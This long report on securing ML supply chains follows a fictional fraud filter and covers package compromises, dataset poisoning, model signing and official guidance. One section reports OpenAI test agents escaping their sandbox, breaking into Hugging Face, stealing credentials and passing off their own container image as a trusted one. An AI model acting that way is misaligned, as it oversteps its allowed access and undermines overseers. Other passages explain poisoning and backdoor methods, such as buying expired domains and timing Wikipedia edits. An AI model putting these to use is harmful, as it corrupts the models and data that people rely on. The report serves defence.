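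*Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026) analyses the malware, which ran whenever Python started, even for a program that never used LiteLLM. This is a serious risk on a training server, where almost everything is written in Python. If the fraud filter's pipeline had installed LiteLLM 1.107.0, the next training run would have started the malware with access to the user reports and the model store.

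The Miasma worm of June 2026 was self-copying malware that used each victim's stolen developer credentials to infect whatever else that developer could publish. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* describes three waves in five days. The first poisoned 32 packages published under Red Hat's name, and the second affected 57 packages. In the third, the attackers added files directly to source repositories. When a developer opened the project, these files made several coding tools, including some AI assistants, run the malware.

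The malicious packages in the first wave reportedly carried valid SLSA provenance records because the attackers had hijacked the credentials of an automated publishing system.

Press coverage concentrated on Microsoft because GitHub's automated defences disabled 73 Microsoft repositories within 105 seconds. Fewer than 73 may have contained the malware, since NSFOCUS describes the malicious change in only one of them. Disabling the repositories also broke other companies' automated builds that depended on them. One of the disabled repositories was called "llm-fine-tuning", and another was a widely copied example of how to connect a language model to a company's documents. The confirmed harm was stolen credentials and interrupted builds at more than 100 organisations, by NSFOCUS's count.

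NSFOCUS attributes Miasma to a group called TeamPCP, which investigators also linked to an earlier compromise of LiteLLM in March. Australian police have charged two men they believe to be members of the group.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. Agents running two of the models escaped from their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, where they expected to find material that would help them with the test.

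According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), attackers gained access through a malicious dataset that exploited the software that processes uploads and made it run commands. The attack used training data to deliver code, much like the malicious model files described earlier, and did not require a model to be trained on the dataset.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers during the break-in and took full control of at least one machine. They also obtained production credentials, read some private data and downloaded four private code repositories.

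Many companies download models from Hugging Face, so it matters a great deal whether the agents changed any. On July 16, Hugging Face said it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or hosted applications, and had checked that its software packages were clean. OpenAI's report does list several things that the agents wrote:

- They created repositories and published datasets of their own.
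- They used a public dataset repository, whose owner the report doesn't name, to store encrypted pieces of a private file.
- They changed a private code repository and proposed the change for inclusion. It never reached a release.

None of this contradicts Hugging Face's statement, if "tampering" means changing a model or dataset that other people use. But the statement may offer limited reassurance, because the agents had found 14 users' credentials and confirmed that the accounts had write access, so they could have altered at least those users' models. Hugging Face also made the statement only three days after the intrusion ended, while it was still investigating. It published a detailed reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on July 27. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out that the public account changed as the evidence did, with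 later corrections to the length of the campaign and the description of the datasets.

The better reason to think that the agents left the models alone is probably that they were trying to solve a test, and a backdoor in someone else's model wouldn't have helped. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's investigation, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". A human intruder with the same access might have tampered with the models.

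The agents did substitute one artefact, inside OpenAI. The company's test systems fetched container images, which package a program with everything it needs to run, through a shared store. An agent got its own image saved there under the name of a trusted one, so any system that requested the trusted image could have received and run the agent's version. OpenAI found no evidence that any did. The same substitution with a model file would be a serious attack on any company that fetches models by name.

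### Expired domains and timed edits

Intruders with stolen credentials can reach private datasets. Public datasets used to be even cheaper to poison, as Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*.

Large datasets of captioned images are usually lists of web addresses and captions, and each developer downloads the pictures from the original sites. Some of those sites later close and their domain names expire. Anyone can then buy a name and put a different picture at the old address. Developers who download the dataset after that get the new picture with the old caption, although the people who compiled the list saw only the original picture.

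Carlini and colleagues checked which domains hosting images in training datasets were for sale. In 2022, an attacker could have bought enough of these domains for $60 to control 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million. The researchers found ten datasets vulnerable to this attack, but did not serve any altered images.

Carlini and colleagues' other attack exploits the timing of Wikipedia's published copies. Wikipedia regularly publishes copies of its whole text, and many language models train on them. Volunteers usually remove vandalism quickly, but a malicious edit made just before the copying program reaches an article stays in the published copy even after volunteers correct the live page. The program works through the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can estimate when to make each edit. Using cautious assumptions and records of past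 edits and reversals, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have got malicious edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way. They didn't vandalise Wikipedia to check the estimate.

These figures describe the datasets as they were in 2022. After the team warned the publishers, six of the ten datasets adopted integrity checks, and a widely used download tool gained an option to compare each picture with its original hash and discard it if it has changed. The check also rejects pictures that legitimate websites have resized or recompressed. For Wikipedia, the team suggested copying articles in random order, or waiting to include edits until volunteers have had time to catch the bad ones.

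Such checks don't help a developer who collects fresh text from the web, because there is no earlier version to compare.

### Tay, Gmail and the Pravda network

The measurement shows that outsiders could have poisoned popular datasets at little cost, but not that anyone did. Three cases often come up as examples of deliberate poisoning outside the laboratory.

The most famous case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew within a day, after users got it to post racist messages. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack. Writers on machine learning security often call this poisoning, because Tay was supposed to learn from its conversations. But some of the worst messages came from a function that made Tay repeat whatever a user typed, which requires no learning. Microsoft didn't explain publicly how much of the rest came from changes to the model, so the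 role of training data is uncertain.

Gmail is a stronger case because spammers deliberately attacked a live filter's training data with the mass "not spam" reports mentioned earlier, and they had an obvious reason to want the filter to fail. Google could also see the attack, because it had the reports and the accounts that sent them. However, the case lacks a measurement of the attack's effect.

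The Pravda network is the most disputed case. It consists of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. Researchers at the American Sunlight Project estimated that they publish more than three million articles a year. The sites have few human readers, and the researchers suggested that their purpose might be to get AI models to absorb the network's claims during training, which they called "LLM grooming".

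In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers. NewsGuard presented this as evidence that the network had "infected" Western AI tools.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, disagreed. In their tests of four chatbots, 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to sites in the Pravda network, often with a warning that the source was unreliable. The references appeared mainly in answers about obscure subjects that few reliable sites had covered. They concluded that the chatbots had searched the web and found little except Pravda's pages.

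The two sets of percentages can't settle the argument because they depend heavily on the questions asked. NewsGuard chose claims it knew the network was promoting, and in some prompts it treated the claim as true or asked for help spreading it. More usefully, it found that 56 of the 450 answers linked directly to the network's articles. Models don't usually reproduce working links to recent articles from memory, so search is the likelier explanation for at least those answers.

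If a chatbot finds Pravda's pages by search, its operator can change the answers the same day by blocking the sites, but this won't help if the claims are in the model's weights. Asking the same questions with search turned off would help show which is the case, though a model might also have picked up the claims from other sites. Experiments with planted promotional text have shown that propaganda can shift a model's preferences, and the network has so many articles online that some have probably entered some model's training data. The claim that the network has changed what models learn is plausible but still unproved.

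### Counting the confirmed cases

The table lists the intrusions and the confirmed harm from each. It leaves out the March compromise of LiteLLM, for which Martin reports only that attackers published malicious versions.

| Intrusion | Way in | Confirmed harm | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShadowRay, 2023–24 | Exposed control panel | Mining, stolen password hashes | Oligo Security |
| ShadowRay 2.0, 2025 | Exposed control panel | Mining, stolen database credentials | Lumelsky and Elbaz |
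| Miasma, June 2026 | Stolen publishing credentials | Stolen credentials, interrupted builds | NSFOCUS |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Dataset that ran code | Stolen credentials, private data and code | Hugging Face; OpenAI |
| LiteLLM gateway, reported August 2026 | Probably known software flaws | Stolen keys, mining | Microsoft |
| RAGFlow, reported August 2026 | Exposed application | Altered code that captured new keys | Microsoft |
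| Kestra, reported August 2026 | Probably a login flaw | Mining, exposed secrets | Microsoft |
| LiteLLM package, October 2026 | Key that nobody revoked | Stolen cloud credentials | Martin |

All eight incidents involve code or credentials, and investigators did not report in any of them that an attacker changed training data or weights to alter a model's behaviour. These incidents outnumber the three cases of possible manipulation of a learning system, and counting the malicious model files found on Hugging Face would widen the gap. People certainly set out to manipulate a learning system in the Tay and Gmail cases, but even that intention is partly a guess in the Pravda case. No one has shown publicly that poisoned training data changed a released model in any of the three.

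One reading is that attackers seldom target data. Cryptocurrency mining pays from the first day, and the LiteLLM thief was testing stolen accounts within hours. Someone who poisons a dataset must wait for the next training run, can't be sure it worked, and then needs a way to profit from it. The Ray attacks support this reading. Many of the attackers controlled machines that were training or serving models, some with datasets attached, but investigators found them mining and stealing credentials.

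The other possible explanation is that data attacks go unnoticed. A cryptocurrency miner raises the electricity bill and processor load, and a stolen key is noticed when the thief uses it, but a well-made backdoor in a model gives no such sign. The companies that reported most of these incidents look for suspicious commands and network traffic, which a false label in training data doesn't produce. Few victims would think to test their models for backdoors after finding a miner.

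Eight cases provide limited evidence about how common data attacks are, as a rough calculation shows. If data attacks were as common as these intrusions but investigators noticed them only a tenth as often, the expected number of known data attacks would be 0.8, and the chance of seeing none would be about 45%. If investigators noticed both kinds equally often, that chance would be about 1 in 3,000. The absence of known data attacks is therefore good evidence against attacks that are both common and easy to spot, but very weak evidence against attacks that are hard to detect. Even these conclusions may be too strong, because the eight are well-publicised cases and not a random sample.

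Both readings are probably partly right, to degrees that vary by target. Poisoning makes most sense for attackers who profit directly from a particular model's mistakes, such as the spammers behind the best-documented attempts. The messaging company's fraudsters also profit this way. For most companies that train models, the incidents suggest that exposed servers and old keys are the first concern. Companies that run fraud filters also have reason to worry about their report buttons.

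## Controls for code, data and model artefacts in one release

No single control covers all of the messaging company's report buttons, training servers and base model. The table lists the main controls for each component and shows where no control is reliable. The bill of materials in the first row is a machine-readable list of the components in a product.

| Task | Code | Training data | Model artefacts |
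|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Bill of materials for libraries and their versions | List of sources and dataset versions | Bill of materials for base models, adapters and tokenizers |
| Integrity | Hashes and signatures on packages | Hash and signature on a frozen copy | One signature over all the model's files |
| Origin | Commit history and signed build record | Log of which account or supplier sent each record; none reliable for web text | Signed training record, often missing for downloaded models |
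| Inspection of content | Code review and static analysis | Checks for format, duplicates and sudden bursts; none reliable against careful poisoning | File scanners for malicious code; none reliable for harmful weights |
| Behavioural testing | Test suites and malformed input | Trial training run; none reliable for hidden triggers | Accuracy and regression tests; none reliable for unknown triggers |
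| Access | Commit rights and compulsory review | Separate storage by trust level; a cap on reports per account | Write access for the training job alone |
| Repair | Patch and rebuild | Remove the suspect source and retrain | Return to an earlier signed version, then retrain |

Controls for code also work well for data and models when the task is to list files, protect them or restrict access, but they work poorly when someone has to judge what a model will learn from a dataset or how it will behave. OpenSSF acknowledges that many defences for machine learning are only probabilistic, which favours an attacker who can keep trying. The company therefore has to make each attempt difficult and be ready to undo one that succeeds. The fraud filter's weekly retraining in week 12 shows how much protection these controls provide.

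### Accepting the week's reports

During the week, new reports go into quarantine, a separate store that the training job can't read. OpenSSF recommends giving every data source a trust level, storing sources of different trust separately, and ensuring that cleaning jobs don't mix them. For the filter, user reports have low trust and messages labelled by the company's staff have high trust.

On Sunday evening, the pipeline checks the reports' format and removes duplicates. It also looks for bursts of activity, such as dozens of new accounts marking similar parcel notices as "not fraud", and sends a sample of reports to staff. Open-source tools such as Great Expectations and Deequ can run the routine checks. OpenSSF calls them a first line of defence against both malformed and poisoned data, but this overstates their protection against poisoning, because a false label on a well-formed message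 doesn't break any formatting rule.

The pipeline then limits how many reports each account can contribute. Suppose an attacker needs 200 false reports. Without a limit, one account is enough, but with a cap of five, the attacker needs 40. The cap has to apply to the whole dataset, because if it reset every week, four accounts could file 200 reports in ten weeks.

Checks make the cap more effective. If they reject 90% of false reports, and rejected reports count towards the cap, the attacker has to file 2,000 reports from 400 accounts. This assumes that each false report has an independent 90% chance of being rejected. An attacker who finds a wording that always passes needs only the original 40 accounts.

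Needing forty accounts is a real obstacle for one fraudster but probably not for groups like the ones that attacked Gmail. The cap also keeps some honest reports out of training, because some honest users report far more than five frauds. The company can still use those extra reports to block individual messages.

### Freezing the data and training in isolation

The pipeline copies the accepted reports and the older data into a read-only dataset, $D_{12}$, then hashes and signs it. An insider who changes labels after this point will cause a mismatch, and the training job will not start. If the signature also covers the settings that determine how much data comes from each source, nobody can change the mix undetected either. But any false report that passed the checks is now part of a correctly signed dataset.

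Training runs on a fresh machine without internet access. The job uses "pinned" libraries, meaning exact versions that the company chose in advance and identifies by hash. A pipeline pinned to an earlier version of LiteLLM would not have installed the malicious version 1.107.0. Pinning also delays security fixes, so someone has to test new versions and update the pinned versions regularly.

The company also pins the base model by hash, so a publisher's later changes can't enter the pipeline unnoticed. Pinning doesn't remove a backdoor that was already in the model. OpenSSF warns that a team following general planning tools may never plan to verify a third-party model or dataset.

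The job can read only the dataset and the base model and write only to one output folder. This makes it hard for malicious code in a library to send the user reports anywhere, but the code could still tamper with the weights the job produces.

When training ends, the build system records the hashes of everything that went in and came out:

$$R_{12} = \big(H(C),\ H(B),\ H(D_{12}),\ s,\ H(W_{12})\big)$$

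Here $H$ is the hash function, and $C$ includes the libraries and settings as well as the company's own code. The build system signs this record with a key that the training job can't reach, so malicious code in the job can't forge a record. An intruder who controls the build system can still forge one, and the Miasma attackers produced valid records for malicious packages in much the same way.

### Testing and releasing the model

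The company compares the new weights with those of the base model. This might reveal a crude edit to a few neurons, but it won't reveal a backdoor that was already in the base model. Backdoor detectors also miss some backdoors and raise false alarms.

The company next tests the model's behaviour on messages that staff have labelled and users can't influence. It can also run the week 11 and week 12 models on the same million recent messages and examine the verdicts that changed. If 0.2% changed, staff would have 2,000 messages, few enough to group by type and sample. This comparison is the closest reviewers will get to a code diff. It can reveal that one gang's notices now pass if some of them are among the million messages, but it won't reveal a trigger that nobody has used yet.

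OpenSSF suggests running the test in a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that the machine's operator can't tamper with. The hardware then signs a statement linking the model, the test data and the score, and the deployment system rejects any model below a set score. This prevents an employee from inflating the result or training on the test data. It doesn't help against a backdoored model whose high score is accurate.

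If the model passes its final test, the company signs it. The serving software checks the signature before loading the file, which stops an intruder from swapping the model between the test and deployment. The software also has to check the version number, because older models have valid signatures too, and an attacker might reinstall one to bring back a known weakness.

The new model first handles 1% of messages, then 10%, then all of them, with the old model handling the rest. A badly broken filter will cause complaints while it affects few people, but a narrow backdoor probably won't. If the gang sends one message in 100,000 and the first stage covers a million messages, only about ten of them will be the gang's, too few to change the complaint rate noticeably. The gang can also wait for the full release before using the backdoor.

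### Build records, model signatures and bills of materials

The record $R_{12}$ is an example of what SLSA calls build provenance. SLSA defines four levels for it:

| Build level | Requirement | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 1 | A record of how the build system made the package | Mistakes and poor documentation |
| 2 | A signed record from a hosted build platform | Tampering after the build |
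| 3 | A hardened build platform | Tampering during the build |

The company needs SLSA build level 3 to keep the signing key away from the training job. Version 1.2 of SLSA also has levels for handling source code. None of the build levels requires anyone to check whether the training data is trustworthy.

A model usually consists of several files, so signing only the weights would let an attacker replace the tokenizer or the configuration. The model-signing format that OpenSSF (2025) released in June 2025 therefore lists the hash of every file and signs the list. The signature is in a separate file, so publishers don't have to repackage the model.

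A user can also verify part of the collection, according to OpenSSF's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* (2025). This is useful because model hubs often offer the same model in several formats and most users download only one. NVIDIA already signs its model versions this way.

Publishers can sign with their own keys or through Sigstore, an open-source signing service. Sigstore's "keyless" option lets a person or an automated job log in and receive a certificate for a newly generated key. The service records the signature in a public log. The publisher then has no long-lived signing key to lose, but anyone who steals the login can sign as the publisher.

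A bill of materials is most useful when a component turns out to be unsafe. If researchers later find a backdoor in the base model, the bill of materials will help the company find every product that uses that model. The build records will show which code and data went into each version, and the signatures will confirm which version is on each server.

CycloneDX and SPDX are the dominant formats for bills of materials. OpenSSF wrote in a 2025 guide that the latest version of SPDX can record information about AI, while CycloneDX didn't yet cover key parts of machine learning pipelines. The guide's reference list describes CycloneDX as supporting bills of materials for AI, so the complaint is probably about missing detail. Accuracy is a harder problem than format coverage. A tool can list a program's libraries by reading its package files, but nobody can reconstruct a full list of training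 sources from a model's weights, so buyers have to trust the publisher's list.

These documents also have no settled way to refer to each other. In a GitHub discussion, a developer who posts as ralphbean asks whether a model's signature should also cover the hashes of related records, such as the build record.

A signature shows who approved a file, not that its content is harmless. A publisher who plants a backdoor in a model can still sign it, and the signature will verify. In OpenSSF's presentation, Marcela Melara of Intel breaks trust in a model into more specific questions, such as where it came from, which data went into it and whether the expected pipeline produced it. These questions are useful, but a company could answer all of them correctly about a fraud filter trained on false reports.

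### Training runs that nobody can repeat exactly

Because training rarely produces the same weights twice, an outsider usually can't check the company's build record by repeating the run and comparing hashes. In *Landseer*, Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues (2026) attribute small differences between runs to graphics processors that don't always perform operations identically, numerical precision that varies between machines, changes in library versions and undocumented data preparation steps. When they reran published defences, they accepted any result within 3% of the original.

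This tolerance is reasonable for research but too loose for security. The models with a backdoor from poisoned pretraining text scored about the same on general benchmarks as the clean one. If an auditor repeated the company's training run and got a similar score, the record would be plausible, but the signed weights could still contain a backdoor that the repeated run didn't produce.

OpenSSF recommends saving the settings, training data and build environment of each run as a reference point. The fraud filter's fine-tuning job is small, so the company might be able to repeat it exactly if it fixes the seed, software and hardware and accepts slower training. An exact repeat would be worth trying because a matching hash is much stronger evidence than a similar score.

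For larger models, the alternative to repeating the training is to trust the machine that did it. Melara presents Atlas, a framework that collects records from each stage of a model's life, links them cryptographically and uses trusted hardware to protect their integrity. This makes the records harder to fake, but the buyer has to trust the hardware's maker and still can't tell whether the data was trustworthy.

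### The move to quantum-resistant signatures

These controls assume that nobody can forge a signature. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods, so a company can't tell from the announcement whether the signatures on its models are at risk.

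The two companies said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. These standards specify algorithms designed to resist quantum computers, which could one day break the signatures now in common use. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. Three days before, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), they and six other companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, had backed the US government's call for a faster move.

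An attacker who could forge the messaging company's signature could pass off a backdoored file as an approved release, but would still need write access to the model store. If the algorithm used to sign last year's models becomes breakable, the company will no longer be able to tell a genuine old model from a forgery, so it should re-sign any version it might want to return to.

The new signatures are much larger. *Quantum Proofing Sigstore* (Conner, 2026) lists about 72 bytes for a common current type and 3,309 or 4,627 bytes for two versions of ML-DSA, one of the NIST standards. This hardly matters for the company, since a year of weekly signatures at the larger size would take up about 240 kilobytes. It matters more for Sigstore, whose public log has to store signatures from many projects.

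Conner compares three designs, which add quantum-resistant signatures to Sigstore's log or to its certificates. All three keep the old type of signature on the artefact itself, so a company that waits for Sigstore to upgrade its services will still have to change how it signs its own files. Trail of Bits' *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* (2026) describes changes that let users of Sigstore's Cosign tool choose among approved algorithms. The developers also implemented ML-DSA to show that the new design could accommodate it.

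When Conner spoke in May 2026, the project had not settled on a design or a timetable. In *Simplicity through Transparency*, Sigstore maintainer Hayden Blauzvern presents a more thorough redesign that relies mainly on the log and gives users much less data to verify.

A signature scheme labelled "post-quantum" can still be insecure. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that researchers using an AI model significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme built to resist quantum computers. No production system was affected. The company should choose a finished NIST standard and build its pipeline so that it can replace the algorithm again without redesigning the rest.

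### Do defences work together?

A company that combines several defences needs to know whether one weakens another. Sharma and colleagues built Landseer to test this automatically. They started with 35 published defences, but 11 had no public code, and others didn't run properly, needed a different kind of data or didn't fit into a shared pipeline. This left 11 usable defences. The team tested more than 700 combinations of them with a small neural network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs.

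They also compared their results with earlier work on 15 pairs of defences. In eight pairs, at least one measure got clearly worse when both defences were active. The table shows the pairs most relevant to poisoning, including one that earlier work had not examined.

| Defences | Result together |
|---|---|
| Removing unusual records before training, and differential privacy | No conflict |
| Differential privacy, and pruning suspicious neurons after training | No conflict |
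| Adversarial training, and pruning | Conflict |
| Watermarking, and pruning | Conflict |
| Removing unusual records before training, and adversarial training | Both defences improved |

Adversarial training uses deliberately altered inputs to make a model less sensitive to small changes. It conflicted with pruning but worked better alongside the removal of unusual records, though both those defences target poisoned data. The stage at which a company applies a defence can therefore matter as much as its purpose.

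Watermarking conflicted with pruning because the watermark in this test was itself a backdoor, which the owner plants to recognise stolen copies, and pruning is meant to remove backdoors. When the pipeline also included pruning or adversarial training, removing unusual records before adding the watermark gave better results than removing them afterwards.

Some of the smaller conflicts may be noise. Sharma and colleagues counted a change of more than 2% as interference, but treated differences of up to 3% between runs as normal when they reproduced published results.

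The finding that other defences still worked with differential privacy is also weaker than it looks. The team set $\varepsilon$ to 50, which lets one record change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to $e^{50}$, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$. Training at that setting needs very little noise, so the finding is unsurprising. It provides little evidence about a useful setting such as $\varepsilon = 2$, and none of the tests used text.

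The fraud filter's developers would have to test their own combination of defences, adding one at a time and repeating every measurement after each addition. They can predict at least one helpful interaction without an experiment, because a cap of five reports per account also limits how much a user's information can influence the model. If training guarantees $\varepsilon = 0.4$ for each report, the guarantee for a whole account is $\varepsilon = 5 \times 0.4 = 2$ in any one release, leaving aside $\delta$. Without the cap, the guarantee for a user with 100 reports would weaken to $\varepsilon = 40$.

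### Repairing a bad release

Suppose the company's staff discover in week 12 that one gang's parcel notices have been getting through since week 9. If an intruder might be involved, the staff should first revoke any keys the intruder could have copied. LiteLLM's developers failed to do this after their leak.

The quickest repair is to reinstall the week 8 model. The serving software normally rejects old versions, so a rollback needs special approval, preferably from two people. The week 8 model was not trained on frauds that appeared later, so it will miss some of them. In the meantime, a few handwritten rules can block the gang's notices and the most common new frauds.

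The company then has to find every model trained on the suspect reports. Because the dataset accumulates, that includes the filters from weeks 9 to 12 and any other product trained on the same data. OpenSSF recommends GUAC, an open-source tool that combines build records and bills of materials into a searchable graph, and says it helps trace a bad prediction to the dataset behind it. The graph contains only what the records contain, so it can show that $D_9$ went into the week 9 model, but not which of a million reports caused the model to classify parcel notices as legitimate.

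Some contamination may be indirect. OpenSSF points out that later training data can depend on what earlier versions of a model did. If the company treats delivered messages that nobody reports as legitimate, the poisoned filter has been adding the gang's notices to the dataset with the wrong label. Removing the gang's false reports would not correct those labels.

Before retraining, staff remove every report from the suspect accounts, including those that look honest. If the gang used 40 accounts with five reports each and staff identify 30 of the accounts, 50 false reports remain. Those might still be enough to create a backdoor, since 50 poisoned examples was at the low end of what one backdoor needed in GPT-3.5 Turbo. Removing more accounts on weaker suspicion would lower this risk but discard more honest reports.

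Because the company starts each week with a fresh copy of the base model, removing the false reports from the dataset is enough to keep the next model from learning from them. A company that keeps training the same weights, as Cursor does with Composer, would have to return to a checkpoint from before the attack and repeat all later training without the suspect data. If the base model itself is the problem, removing the reports won't fix it, and the company needs a different base model.

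The repaired model must pass the same tests as any other release, plus new ones based on the gang's notices. Staff should also keep the bad model, isolated from production, and run both models on the same messages. If they trained both with the same code, base model and settings, differences much larger than the usual variation between runs will show the effect of the suspect reports. The company can make this comparison only because it kept its old datasets and build records.

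## What official guidance asks for and what surveys find in practice

Governments and standards bodies now recommend most of the controls that the messaging company used for its week 12 release. Almost none of this advice is binding yet, and little of it comes with evidence that the controls stop attacks.

### The May 2025 guidance on training data

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency (NSA) issued advice on protecting the data that AI systems learn from, jointly with two other US agencies (CISA and the FBI) and the national cybersecurity centres of Australia, New Zealand and the UK. The advice, NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), is written mainly for government bodies, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure, but any company can use it.

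They divide the risks into three areas. The data supply chain covers datasets and models that come from somebody else. Maliciously modified data includes poisoning. Data drift means that live inputs gradually stop resembling the training data, which happens without any attacker. The agencies recommend ten practices:

1. Use reliable sources and record where data came from.
2. Use hashes to check that data has not changed in storage or transit.
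3. Sign the original data and every revision.
4. Process data on trusted infrastructure.
5. Classify data by sensitivity and restrict access to it.
6. Encrypt data.
7. Store data on certified devices.
8. Use privacy-preserving techniques such as differential privacy.
9. Erase drives securely before reusing or discarding them.
10. Reassess the risks regularly.

Most of this advice covers ordinary data security. It helps stop people from stealing or altering data the company has already accepted. Only the advice on sources deals directly with whether the company should have accepted that data.

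The agencies want whoever changes a dataset to sign the change. This suits a dataset that staff label by hand, because if an employee relabels 500 messages, the signature shows who did it. But no employee is responsible for the content of the 40,000 user reports that arrive in a week, so signing those would only protect them from later changes. The agencies also asked for quantum-resistant signatures, 19 months before Anthropic and OpenAI announced their findings about current cryptography.

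Where feasible, signed data should go into an append-only database, so that a cropped image, for example, becomes a new entry beside the original. If the database fails its certificate check, training should stop until someone has audited all of it. A company that must also honour erasure requests can't keep every message for ever, so it would probably have to store messages separately and keep only their hashes in the permanent record.

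### Weak points in the guidance

The agencies suggest using the speed of a change in the data to tell drift from poisoning. Gradual changes are more likely to be drift, and abrupt ones are more likely to be an attack. But one of their examples of drift is a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres, which would change the data overnight. A fraudster can also poison the data gradually by filing a few false reports a week. The rule may help staff decide which alert to look at first, but it doesn't justify dismissing a slow change.

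Another suggestion, for cases with few poisoned examples, is to add clean data until the model "forgets" them. Experiments published later in 2025 give little support for this. Souly and colleagues found that the amount of clean data barely affected the number of poisoned examples an attacker needed, and Clarke and colleagues found a case in which clean data strengthened a backdoor. The advice may still work against cruder attacks that aim to lower accuracy, where the share of bad data probably matters more.

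For text and images from the open web, the agencies recommend checking for consensus across websites. For example, a developer might trust an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many sites. This would hinder an attacker who buys a few expired domains, but it wouldn't stop the Pravda network, which repeats its claims on about 150 sites.

### What could a provider truthfully certify?

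The agencies advise companies to consider requiring a formal certificate from anyone who supplies a dataset or model, stating that it is free from "known compromised data". A publisher that has never examined its data can sign immediately because it knows of no poison in it, while one that searches carefully must first decide what to do about each suspicious page it finds. The certificate therefore gives publishers a reason not to check their data, unless buyers also ask about the search.

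A careful publisher can truthfully certify that it removed every poisoned document it found and still release a poisoned model. If an attacker gets 2,500 poisoned documents into the publisher's web crawl and the publisher's filter catches 90% of them, 250 remain, which would have been enough for the gibberish backdoor.

| Statement | Can a provider truthfully make it? | Value to the buyer |
|---|---|---|
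| "The data contains no poison" | Not for data from the open web | Would settle the matter |
| "We know of no poison in the data" | Yes, even without looking | Very little on its own |
| "Our filters caught this share of the poison we planted as a test" | Yes, after running the test | Shows how well the filters handle known attacks |
| "The data came from these addresses on these dates" | Yes, with good records | Allows a check when someone discovers a poisoned site |
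| "This file came from our training run" | Yes, with a signed build record | Rules out a later swap |

The NSA and its partners say providers should ideally describe how they filter data and supply test results. They acknowledge that filtering web-scale data is still a "best-effort endeavor" and that they can't prescribe exact methods. A buyer would learn more from the test results than from the certificate. The messaging company may get neither, because it downloaded its base model from a public site and has no contract with the publisher.

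### NIST, ETSI and OWASP on data and models

*Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) extends NIST's general framework for secure software to AI. It adds high-priority tasks for protecting training data and weights from unauthorised changes, and for analysing data for signs of poisoning before use. Tracking the origin of data has medium priority, and developers should record when the origin is unknown.

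Some of the priorities look odd in light of later tests. Scanning every model for malware and backdoors falls under a high-priority task, although no scanner finds backdoors reliably. Safer ways of saving models, which can remove the risk of the file format running code, are only suggested for consideration under a low-priority task. However, the priorities apply to whole tasks, and the low-priority one is mainly about compilers and build tools. Booth and colleagues also expect organisations to set their own priorities.

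The European standards body ETSI wrote its document as a set of requirements, with "shall" for obligations and "should" for recommendations. Several provisions of ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) fit the fraud filter closely:

- The company must repeat its data checks whenever it revises the model in response to user feedback, which means every Sunday.
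- It must rerun evaluations on any released model it plans to use. This would catch a publisher who invents a benchmark score, but not the backdoored coding models in *Kerkoporta*, whose good scores were genuine.
- If it uses a poorly documented model, it must justify the choice in writing, assess the risk and share the explanation with users.
- It should be able to restore a known good state.

ETSI warns that developers will probably discover poison in public training data only after training, "if at all", so it requires them to document where the data came from. The record should include at least the source, such as a page's address, and the date and time of collection. If someone later reports a poisoned site, the developer can check whether the dataset includes it. Developers can meet this requirement, which is less demanding than proving that the data is clean.

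ETSI requires developers who share model components to publish hashes but does not require signatures, although a hash alone gives limited protection. Booth and colleagues accept either a hash or a signature.

OWASP, a non-profit organisation known for its lists of common software flaws, runs an open guide called the AI Exchange. Its page *Development-time threats* points out that machine learning engineers need real data during development, whereas programmers usually test software on invented data and keep customers' real data in the production system. The most sensitive material is therefore in the environment that companies tend to guard less closely, which ordinary security teams can easily miss. The guide recommends separate areas for incoming data, data engineering and training, with different access rights in each. For example, an application engineer might be able to read the training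 data but not change it.

The guide also recommends recording a hash of the approved weights after training and checking the file against it before deployment. Some of its advice is out of date. It describes OpenSSF's model-signing specification as work in progress, although OpenSSF released the format in June 2025.

### Which of these documents bind anyone?

Only the EU's AI Act will bind private companies directly. Article 15, which covers the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of "high-risk" AI systems, requires providers to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on training data and on the pretrained components they use. It doesn't prescribe specific controls such as signatures, so what providers must do in practice will depend largely on technical standards that are still being prepared.

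The EU has postponed Article 15, which was due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the amending regulation took effect on July 27, 2026, less than a week before that deadline. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for standalone systems in the Act's list of high-risk uses, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The delay gives the standards committee more time.

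Article 15 probably doesn't apply to the fraud filter. The list of high-risk uses covers areas such as hiring, education and credit scoring, and doesn't obviously include filtering fraudulent messages. The company still has to protect its users' personal data under the GDPR.

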